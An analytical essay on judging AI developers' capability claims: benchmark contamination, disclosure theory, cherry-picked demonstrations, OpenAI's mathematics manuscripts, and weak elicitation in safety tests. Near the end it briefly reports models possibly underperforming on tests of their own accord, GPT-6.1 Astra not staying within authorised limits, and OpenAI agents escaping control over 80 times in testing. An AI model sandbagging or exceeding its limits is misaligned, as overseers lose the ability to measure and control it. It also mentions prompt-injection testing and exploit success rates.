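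An evaluator can partly separate these by writing new tests and seeing which scores fall, allowing for any difference in difficulty:

| Explanation | New questions in the same format | Same skill in a different format |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score falls | Score falls |
| Training towards the test's style | Score holds | Score falls |
| The held-out test measures a different skill | Score holds | Score holds |

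Omission isn't in the table because no pattern of scores can reveal it. If a model is weak at something, the developer may have run the test and hidden the result, or may never have run it. Only a record of what the developer tested would show which happened.

The middle column describes a fresh parallel test, meaning new questions produced by a method as close as possible to the original's. The new questions may be slightly harder, so the evaluator also needs a reference model that can't have seen the original questions. In an invented example, a suspect model scores 90% on the public test and 82% on the fresh one, while the reference model scores 80% and 78%. The suspect model fell by 8 points and the reference model by 2, so the estimated effect of contamination is 6 points.

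That estimate is noisy because it combines four scores. With 1,000 questions in each test, its standard error is at most about 2.4 points if the models tend to miss the same questions, so an estimate of 6 points would be fairly convincing evidence of contamination. With 200 questions, about as many as GPQA Diamond has, the standard error could be 5.3 points, and the same estimate would be weak evidence. Detecting a modest amount of contamination therefore takes many new questions, and good ones are expensive to write.

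In 2024, researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new human-written problems designed to match those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families scored lower at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little sign of it.

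Annual contests are a cheaper source of fresh questions. MathArena, a project that began in 2025, runs models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, an American school contest on which many developers had been reporting scores. Each contest's problems are fresh only until new models train on them, so an evaluator has to keep moving to later contests.

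A small check of this kind is possible for V4 Pro. DeepSeek reported a score of 95.2% on a contest from February 2026, two months before the release, and CAISI measured 96–97% on three older contests. The scores are similar, so there is no sign of serious contamination in contest mathematics. But they are all so close to 100% that a moderate effect would be hard to see, and even two months may be long enough for problems to reach the training data.

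PortBench can't settle the question for programming, because it isn't a parallel version of SWE-bench Verified: it tests rewriting a whole program rather than fixing a reported bug. V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4.6 scored only 19 points lower. That difference is weak evidence of contamination, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 32 points lower. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini also got the same score on the cyber-security test, which is public. More likely, both models are good at well-practised kinds of task and weaker at long or unfamiliar ones. That pattern could come from training towards a style or a real difference in skill at least as easily as from contamination.

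### Should readers assume the worst about a missing score?

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds a result. In their models, the seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Buyers who know that the seller could have disclosed should take silence as a sign of low quality, so almost every seller ends up disclosing.

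Suppose three developers have models that would score 80, 60 and 40 on a test. Buyers can't tell the models apart, and value each one at the score they expect it to get.

1. If all three stay silent, buyers expect the average, 60. The developer with 80 gains by publishing.
2. Buyers now know that a silent developer has 60 or 40, and expect 50. The developer with 60 gains by publishing too.
3. Only the developer with 40 is left. Buyers value its model at 40 whether or not it publishes.

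Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, nobody would need to force developers to publish their scores, because readers could infer that a missing score was a bad one.

It breaks down if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs the equivalent of 15 points, perhaps because the details help competitors. The developer with 80 still publishes, since 65 is better than the 50 that buyers would assign to silence. The developer with 60 would be left with 45, so it stays quiet, and buyers can't distinguish it from the developer with 40.

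Ronald Dye found another reason in 1985, which is that buyers may not know whether the seller has a result at all. Let q be the chance that a developer never ran the test, whatever its model's quality. The developers that did run it and got 80 or 60 publish. Silence then comes from untested models, whose average is 60, and from tested ones that got 40, so buyers value a silent developer's model at

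V = ( 60q + 40(1 − q)/3 ) / ( q + (1 − q)/3 )

| Chance that the developer never ran the test | Value of a silent developer's model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 55 |
| 90% | 59 |

When buyers think there is an even chance that the test was never run, the weakest developer gains 15 points by hiding its result, while a developer that didn't run the test loses 5.

How suspicious a missing score is depends on the test. Nearly every developer runs GPQA Diamond, so a launch table without it deserves suspicion. DeepSeek had no access to PortBench, so the lack of a PortBench score in its report isn't evidence that it was hiding anything. Most benchmarks fall between these two cases.

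Developers can also have practical reasons for leaving out scores. In *DeepSeek-V4*, some scores for rival models are missing because those models' APIs were too busy or failed to answer many of the requests.

The worst-case assumption can be wrong, as it was for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published no cyber-security results, and a suspicious reader would have guessed that the model was weak there. CAISI found that its cyber-security capability was similar to Opus 4.6's, a model only about four months older, while its overall capability was about six months behind. Z.ai also reported nothing on attacks that hijack an AI agent through the emails and documents it reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind, and none succeeded.

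A high cyber-security score attracts customers but may also attract regulators, so publishing one may not benefit the developer. This could explain such modesty, though the simple theory leaves it out. DeepSeek's behaviour seems to fit the simple theory better. Its V4 report had no cyber-security tests, and CAISI later found that V4 Pro did poorly on them. DeepSeek did include them in its report on V4.1-Flash, where it claimed the best results of any open-weight model. The difference may still be a coincidence, since interest in these tests grew during 2026.

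Committing to a list of tests in advance, as CAISI says it did, removes most of the ambiguity. If a developer announced its list before testing, readers would know that it had run, or at least planned to run, any listed test whose result was missing, and they could treat the omission as bad news.

### Do buyers make good use of disclosure?

The theory also holds only if buyers draw the right conclusions. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI* with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

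Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were "lemons", the economists' word for products with hidden faults. Lemons were right only 15% of the time, while good systems were right 90% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so delegating to a good system would improve their results and delegating to a lemon would worsen them.

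With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, much as a model can do well on a public benchmark and badly elsewhere. Full disclosure added a label for the quality of the training data, which identified every lemon. The researchers used full disclosure only with nine lemons, for comparison.

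A high accuracy label is better evidence that a system is good when lemons are rare. With three lemons, eight systems have high labels and seven of them are good, so a participant who picks one of the eight at random has an 87.5% chance of getting a good system. With six lemons the chance is four in six, or 67%, and with nine it is one in four.

| Lemons out of ten | Disclosure | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with none |
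|---|---|---|
| 3 | Partial | 36 |
| 6 | Partial | 24 |
| 9 | Partial | 8 (not significant) |
| 9 | Full | 91 |

Partial disclosure helped people earn more because they chose better systems when they delegated, not because they delegated more often. When the number of lemons doubled to six, these better choices almost made up for the increase. So even an incomplete label can be useful, as long as most products aren't bad.

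People were much worse at coping without labels. They saw the result of every decision, but over 30 rounds they barely improved at estimating how many lemons there were. They guessed too many when lemons were rare and too few when lemons were common. Even with full disclosure, participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 58% of their decisions.

The experiment doesn't test unravelling directly, because Erlei and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, so no seller decided what to reveal and no participant had to interpret a seller's silence. Prices were also fixed. But unravelling requires buyers to reason about products they know nothing about, and the participants did this badly even with repeated feedback. Erlei and colleagues also cite food-labelling studies in which makers of healthier products disclosed voluntarily, others often didn't, and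 compulsory labels changed what people bought.

### What developers' reports contain

Only eight of the 40 technical reports covered by *The novelty exposed* include any independent checks. If unravelling worked well, we would expect many more to include them, because developers with good models would want to prove that their models are good.

Outside evaluation doesn't seem to be becoming more common. Four of the 14 reports from before 2024 include some, compared with four of the 26 since then, although these numbers are too small to establish a decline. *DeepSeek-V4*, which is in the sample, has no third-party results, though DeepSeek reran some of the rival models itself. None of the 26 later reports gives results from more than one training run, so readers can't see how much a score would vary if the developer trained the same model again.

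Dye's argument suggests that readers shouldn't infer much from this. A developer usually publishes its report with the model, before most outsiders can test it, so there may have been no independent result to include. The copied comparison scores in 22 of the reports are a clearer problem for the reader. The developer also chose which rivals and tests to show, so a reported lead can reflect both that choice and a difference in method.

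The counts need some caution. Two language models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two models agreed on third-party evaluation in 93% of the reports. A program confirmed that every quotation the models relied on was real, but no person has checked their interpretations. The sample also leaves out 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper, and outsiders have even less information for judging those.

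## What does a demonstration show about capability?

A genuine demonstration, such as a solved mathematics problem or a video of a model at work, shows that the model can produce a result but not how often it does. The number of attempts the developer made largely determines how much the demonstration should change an outsider's estimate.

### How much one success should change an estimate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting something to show is

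P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 5%) and its developer makes 50 attempts (N = 50), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%. The developer will therefore very probably have a success to film.

Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable, succeeding half the time, or unreliable, succeeding 5% of the time, and assumes that the developer will publish a success if it gets one. When the developer publishes a demonstration, the outsider should apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by the chance of a demonstration from a reliable model divided by the chance of one from an unreliable model.

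| Attempts | Chance of a demonstration, reliable model | Chance, unreliable model | Ratio | New probability that the model is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.1 | 52% |

A successful demonstration is strong evidence that a model is reliable if it was the only attempt, but almost no evidence if the developer chose it from 50 attempts. Even then, it shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

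The conclusion can reverse if the developer also says how many attempts succeeded. An unreliable model has about a 20% chance of succeeding exactly once in 50 tries, while a reliable one has practically no chance of succeeding so rarely. An outsider who learns that only one of 50 attempts succeeded should be almost certain that the model is unreliable, so a developer with that record looks better if it doesn't disclose the count.

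When N is unknown, the outsider has to average over its plausible values. If 1, 10 and 50 attempts seem equally likely beforehand, a reliable model produces a demonstration 83% of the time and an unreliable one 46% of the time. Seeing a demonstration then raises the probability that the model is reliable from 50% to 65%. It should also change the outsider's estimate of N, because more attempts make a success more likely. The probability of 50 attempts rises from 33% to about 50%, and the probability of only one falls to 14%.

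Retrying doesn't work on every task. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the FrontierMath problems 32 times, and the share it had solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each problem on each run, that share would have reached about 97%, so its chance on many problems must have been close to zero. But a developer can also get a demonstration by trying many different tasks and showing the ones that worked, so an outsider needs to know how many tasks the developer tried as well as how many times it tried each.

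### Facts a reader needs

The mathematician Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used and the overlap with earlier literature often stay undisclosed. Those facts matter outside mathematics too, along with a few others:

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
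| Number of attempts and tasks | A success means less if there were many chances to get one |
| Who chose the task | A developer can pick one that suits its model |
| Human help | A person may have done the hard part |
| Editing | Cuts can hide delays, hints and failures |
| Cost | A result may be too expensive to repeat, and failed attempts cost money too |
| Whether the answer already existed | The model may have found the answer instead of working it out |
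| Whether others can check the output | Without a check, outsiders have only the developer's word |

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond in real time to a person's voice and live video. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google later confirmed that it had used written prompts and still frames from the footage. The video's description mentioned only that Google had sped up the responses, though a blog post published at the same time explained how Google had made the video.

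Google answered that the prompts and outputs were real. Fortune (2023) reported that Google vice president Sissie Hsiao said on stage that the video was "completely real" and added that the company had shortened parts for brevity.

That defence applies to Gemini's answers, but not to the help it got from someone at Google, who chose the frames and typed the prompts. Gemini therefore didn't have to understand speech, notice the important moment in a video or keep up with a conversation. In The Decoder's view (2023), the model did have the underlying image skills, which was unsurprising because GPT-4 already had them. The video was decent evidence that Gemini could answer written questions about selected pictures, but no evidence that it could do what viewers thought they saw it do.

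### When the answer already existed

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which AI companies use as a test. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how an OpenAI claim about these problems became stronger from one post to the next in October 2025. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

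Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom's site listed them as open because he didn't know about those papers. Weil deleted his post, according to The Decoder.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the list's curator had missed. This was evidence that it could search the literature well, but Weil's wording suggested that it could produce original proofs.

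Earlier work is harder to trace when it hasn't been published. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Claude could still have reached the result independently. But if the group's findings were unpublished, the usual check, a search of published papers, can't rule out that Claude used them. The best evidence would be Anthropic's records of what information the model had received, which outsiders don't have.

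OpenAI faces a similar allegation over its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it.

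A model's answer is often partly new and partly taken from earlier work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. It said that for each problem, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Mathematicians build on each other's ideas all the time, and the proofs are no less correct for it, but the model contributed less than the announcement implied.

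This kind of overlap is easier to account for when it is disclosed. *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* (pharmaphorum) reports that in a protein-design test Anthropic published, Claude had access to existing contest entries in four of the six contests, though it was told not to start from existing designs. A cautious reader can give more weight to the other two contests.

### Erdős problems under a fixed budget

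OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten August results as "a selection". OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per result. Willison (2026) pointed out that this figure leaves out the problems on which OpenAI spent $2,000 and got nothing. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each to get these ten results, each result would have cost $20,000.

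Epoch AI and Bloom set up a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, in which every failure counts. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He had earlier criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the solved ones were obscure and could be solved with standard methods. He therefore chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

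*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test in which a model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

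Even this result required a judgement about cost. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disallowed a third solution because it had cost $405.

They made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures. The table adds a 95% range for each conjecture's success rate, calculated as if the attempts were alike.

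| Problem | Solved in | Range for success rate | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 54–100% | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40–100% | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7–93% | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300. Every solution to the other three problems it solved cost more. If Epoch AI repeated the scored run, Astra would probably solve two problems again. It reached five through larger budgets and repeated attempts, which is why Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives 3% as the score and reports the other attempts separately.

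Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, about three each, and solved none. This is weak evidence about any single conjecture, because even with a 30% chance of success per attempt, Astra would fail all three attempts about a third of the time. But 172 failures together suggest an average success rate per attempt below about 2%.

All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. A company that reported only its cheapest success could truthfully have said that Astra solved problem 74 for $47.

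The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. So the score is best read as the chance of solving and formalising such a problem for $300.

A developer can also give a fair count by attempting every problem in a set chosen by outsiders. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten problems set by leading mathematicians. Experts judged about five of its solutions correct, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 81%, but readers at least know about the failures.

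### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it also gave an approximate number of attempts. Liu puts it at about 4,000 problems. The success rate still depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 | 18% |
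| A family of results | 372 | 9% |
| A family with a Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The last row uses the figure in Infobae that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and assumes one main result per family. Some results are only partial solutions, so even 4% isn't strictly the rate at which the model solves problems.

It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. A model may succeed much more often on questions it picks than on questions people ask it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders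 work out success rates by field and difficulty.

FrontierMath Erdős offers a partial check because Bloom fixed its list of 68 conjectures before the October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them had solutions from any source by 29 October, many from OpenAI's release, so OpenAI's published proofs covered at most 25% of the list. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because the newer model may have had many attempts and a much larger budget. But it suggests that OpenAI's results weren't confined to easy or obscure questions.

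OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error within a day of releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says that its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts.

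Later checks found many more mistakes but few that were fatal. Liu reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all claiming progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. Liu presents the tool as his own group's work, so he has an interest in its success, and the eleven preprints aren't a random sample. Still, finding mistakes in all eleven suggests that they are common in the other preprints.

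The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but the share with errors is at least that high, because experts have had little time to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

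A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but it only establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper or press release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the written paper, but Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

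OpenAI's announcement about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is more sharply disputed. OpenAI said it had proved the theory's existence, which is part of another million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. If that is right, the announcement would be misleading even if the code passed every check.

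FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of this problem by fixing the Lean statements before any model starts, and the checking software rejects a proof of any other statement. Bloom reviewed the Lean statements that Epoch AI had generated with AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the Firefox figures

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview seem much more informative than a single success because they are success rates. The company tested whether its models could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in 1% of attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 72%.

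One critic objected that a commentator had repeated these numbers without the details needed to interpret them. The test used a copy of Firefox with important defences removed. Mythos Preview's successes also relied almost entirely on two bugs, which the browser's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic took them out, the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

The 4.4% comes from Anthropic's own follow-up test, so the objection is mainly to how others used the 72%. The 72% shows that the model could exploit certain weaknesses very reliably, which matters because an attacker may need only one weakness. The 4.4% is a better guide to how the model would do against a version without those two bugs, though that version still has fewer defences than the real browser. Comparing the 4.4% with Opus 4.6's 1% would be unfair, because the older model's figure comes from the test that included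 both bugs.

The critic also says that an independent analysis found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller open models. This weakens any claim that only Mythos Preview could find them. It has less bearing on the 72%, which measures whether a model could turn a bug into a working attack.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated computer network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from 7% to 65%, but an outside body chose the task and counted the failures. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% on each step. The test result is evidence that the model can carry out long attacks, at least in simulation. It doesn't confirm the 72% figure, which comes from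 a different task.

### An advertised figure that a regulator challenged

A vague claim that a system "can" do something is hard to disprove, because one success makes it true, however often the system fails. A claimed rate is easier to test. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing, the tool was 53% accurate, while random guessing would average 50% on an equal mix of human and AI writing.

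Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the tool were 98% accurate on the kinds of texts tested, its score on even 100 of them would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and 53% would be about 32 standard errors too low. The choice of texts could matter a great deal, since a detector may work well on one kind of writing and badly on another. But an advertisement with a single accuracy figure gives buyers reason to expect that accuracy on their own texts. If Workado had only shown its detector catching a few AI-written essays, a test that found 53% accuracy wouldn't have contradicted the demonstration.

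## Can outsiders tell when a developer has more capability than it shows?

A developer's public record can also make its systems look weaker than they are. The developer's tests may not have brought out a model's full ability, it may have a better model that it hasn't released yet, or it may know about a capability and keep it quiet. Outsiders can prove that the tests fell short by getting a higher score from the same model, and they can work out how long some releases were delayed. It is hardest to prove that a developer deliberately kept a capability quiet, because that requires evidence of what it knew and why it said nothing. A model may also underperform on tests of its own accord, which would lower independent scores as well as the developer's.

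### Weak elicitation in safety tests

Developers want high scores in the benchmark tables they publish when they launch a model. They have less reason to want high scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyber-attack, because a low score lets them release the model with fewer safeguards.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's reports on such tests. Its main complaint is that the companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice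 tests without human scores for comparison. For one group of three cyber-security tests, Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had already passed two of them.

He also argues that the companies elicit badly, so that their scores are too low:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR | The tester |
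| A set of cyber-security tests, Meta model | 5%, by Meta | 100%, by other researchers | Better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |

Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 on RE-Bench, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the reported improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation caused the gap. This is plausible, but other differences in set-up could explain part of it.

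The Meta case is clearer, because the model scored 5% on a test where it might have been able to score 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but that test couldn't have shown it.

In the Google DeepMind case, only the scoring rule changed, which gave the model more chances to succeed. The higher figure is better when a user can easily recognise a good answer, and the lower one for work that nobody will check.

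Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked", because public information doesn't allow a systematic review. They show that developers sometimes greatly understate capabilities, but they don't support his broader conclusion that reported capabilities are, overall, substantially below the true ones. Donahue found the opposite tendency on ordinary benchmarks, where developers' scores were about five points above independent ones. Developers may try less hard on tests where a high score is unwelcome. But those tests also tend to involve long tasks with tools, which make a model's full capability harder to elicit, and the examples can't separate the two explanations.

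In reply to the review, one reader argued that high thresholds for danger are reasonable because the tests don't require long-term memory and so exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice. That is a fair reason to doubt that a high score means danger, but it doesn't help determine whether the score itself is too low.

### What three safety reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at whether readers get enough information to judge. They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard all three had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately, then the whole group settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the grades.

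Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and eight were met in full. The reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question or the full details of its elicitation, or said what concrete results would have overturned its conclusion. Without the elicitation details, an outsider can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak test. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that these details could help attackers or competitors, and suggest that developers show them to an independent body that can vouch for the method.

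One version of a test can miss progress that another version shows. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models have to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to separate the two models. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding the improvement.

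The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM came out. Reed and colleagues chose them partly for their detail, so other companies' reports at the time were probably less informative. Reports may have improved since.

### How long developers keep models to themselves

Better elicitation can't reveal the capabilities of a model that outsiders can't access. Delaney and Acharya (2025) say in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that leading models spend months inside a company before release, partly for safety testing and refinement. They add that a company may also have a commercial reason to wait, because it may prefer to speed up its own research with a model rather than sell the same help to competitors.

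A few delays have dates:

| Model | Earliest date outsiders know of | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Announced December 2024 | Released 16 April 2025, about four months later |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Gold-medal-level result, July 2025 | Still unreleased in late August, with release expected to take months |
| Claude Mythos | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | Still not public four months later |
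| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release in September |

The Mythos date comes from the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These are mostly minimum delays, since a company has a model before it announces it. The o3 delay is also inexact, because the model OpenAI released differed from the preview it had announced. A delay doesn't imply secrecy. Anthropic openly held Mythos back, and according to the same blog post, the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

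The sample is biased because outsiders can measure a delay only for models they know about. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Many may have been minor variants, but the leak gives some idea of how many models a company can have that it never announces.

### How much capability can a delay hide?

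A rough estimate of the hidden capability is the pace of progress multiplied by the delay. Epoch AI's index of general capability, the ECI, has recently risen by about 15 points a year at the frontier. A four-month delay would therefore hide about

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

This is a bit more than the 3-point difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The estimate grows if the delay is longer or if progress inside the company is faster than the public trend:

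| Delay | 15 points a year | 22.5 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 4 months | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 8 months | 10 | 15 | 20 |

These figures apply on the day of a release. If a company releases a model every three months, each with a four-month delay, then its best public model is seven months old just before the next release. If capabilities improve by 15 points a year, the gap by then is nearly 9 points.

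A company can't hide faster internal progress for long if its release delay stays the same. If it doubled its pace and kept releasing models four months late, its releases would start improving at the new pace four months later. The delay has to grow for the public trend to stay at 15 points a year while the internal one runs at 30. A 5-point gap would grow to 20 points in a year, and the newest public model would then match what the company had eight months earlier. Lengthening delays are therefore a warning sign, and outsiders can look for them whenever a company discloses when it first used a model.

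The calculation gives an upper bound only if both inputs are upper limits. It also describes general capability, so it can miss a large lead in one field. Suppose an internal model scores 40 percentage points higher than the public one on one test out of 20 and the same on the rest. Its average is only 2 points higher, which would badly mislead anyone who cares about that skill. Outsiders learned from the Olympiad result, and again from the 722 manuscripts in 2026, that OpenAI had an unreleased model that was unusually strong in mathematics, but they could not convert either into points on a general index.

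### Deliberate withholding

When a company doesn't publish a test score, outsiders can't tell whether it hid the result or never ran the test unless they get internal results, messages or testimony.

The closest thing to such evidence so far is a lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them. The claim would also be consistent with an ordinary delay between developing a model and releasing it.

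In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If so, the admission is decent evidence that the public record was missing something important, since the number came from the company. But a count of incidents doesn't measure capability, and the number depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. OpenAI told NPR that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

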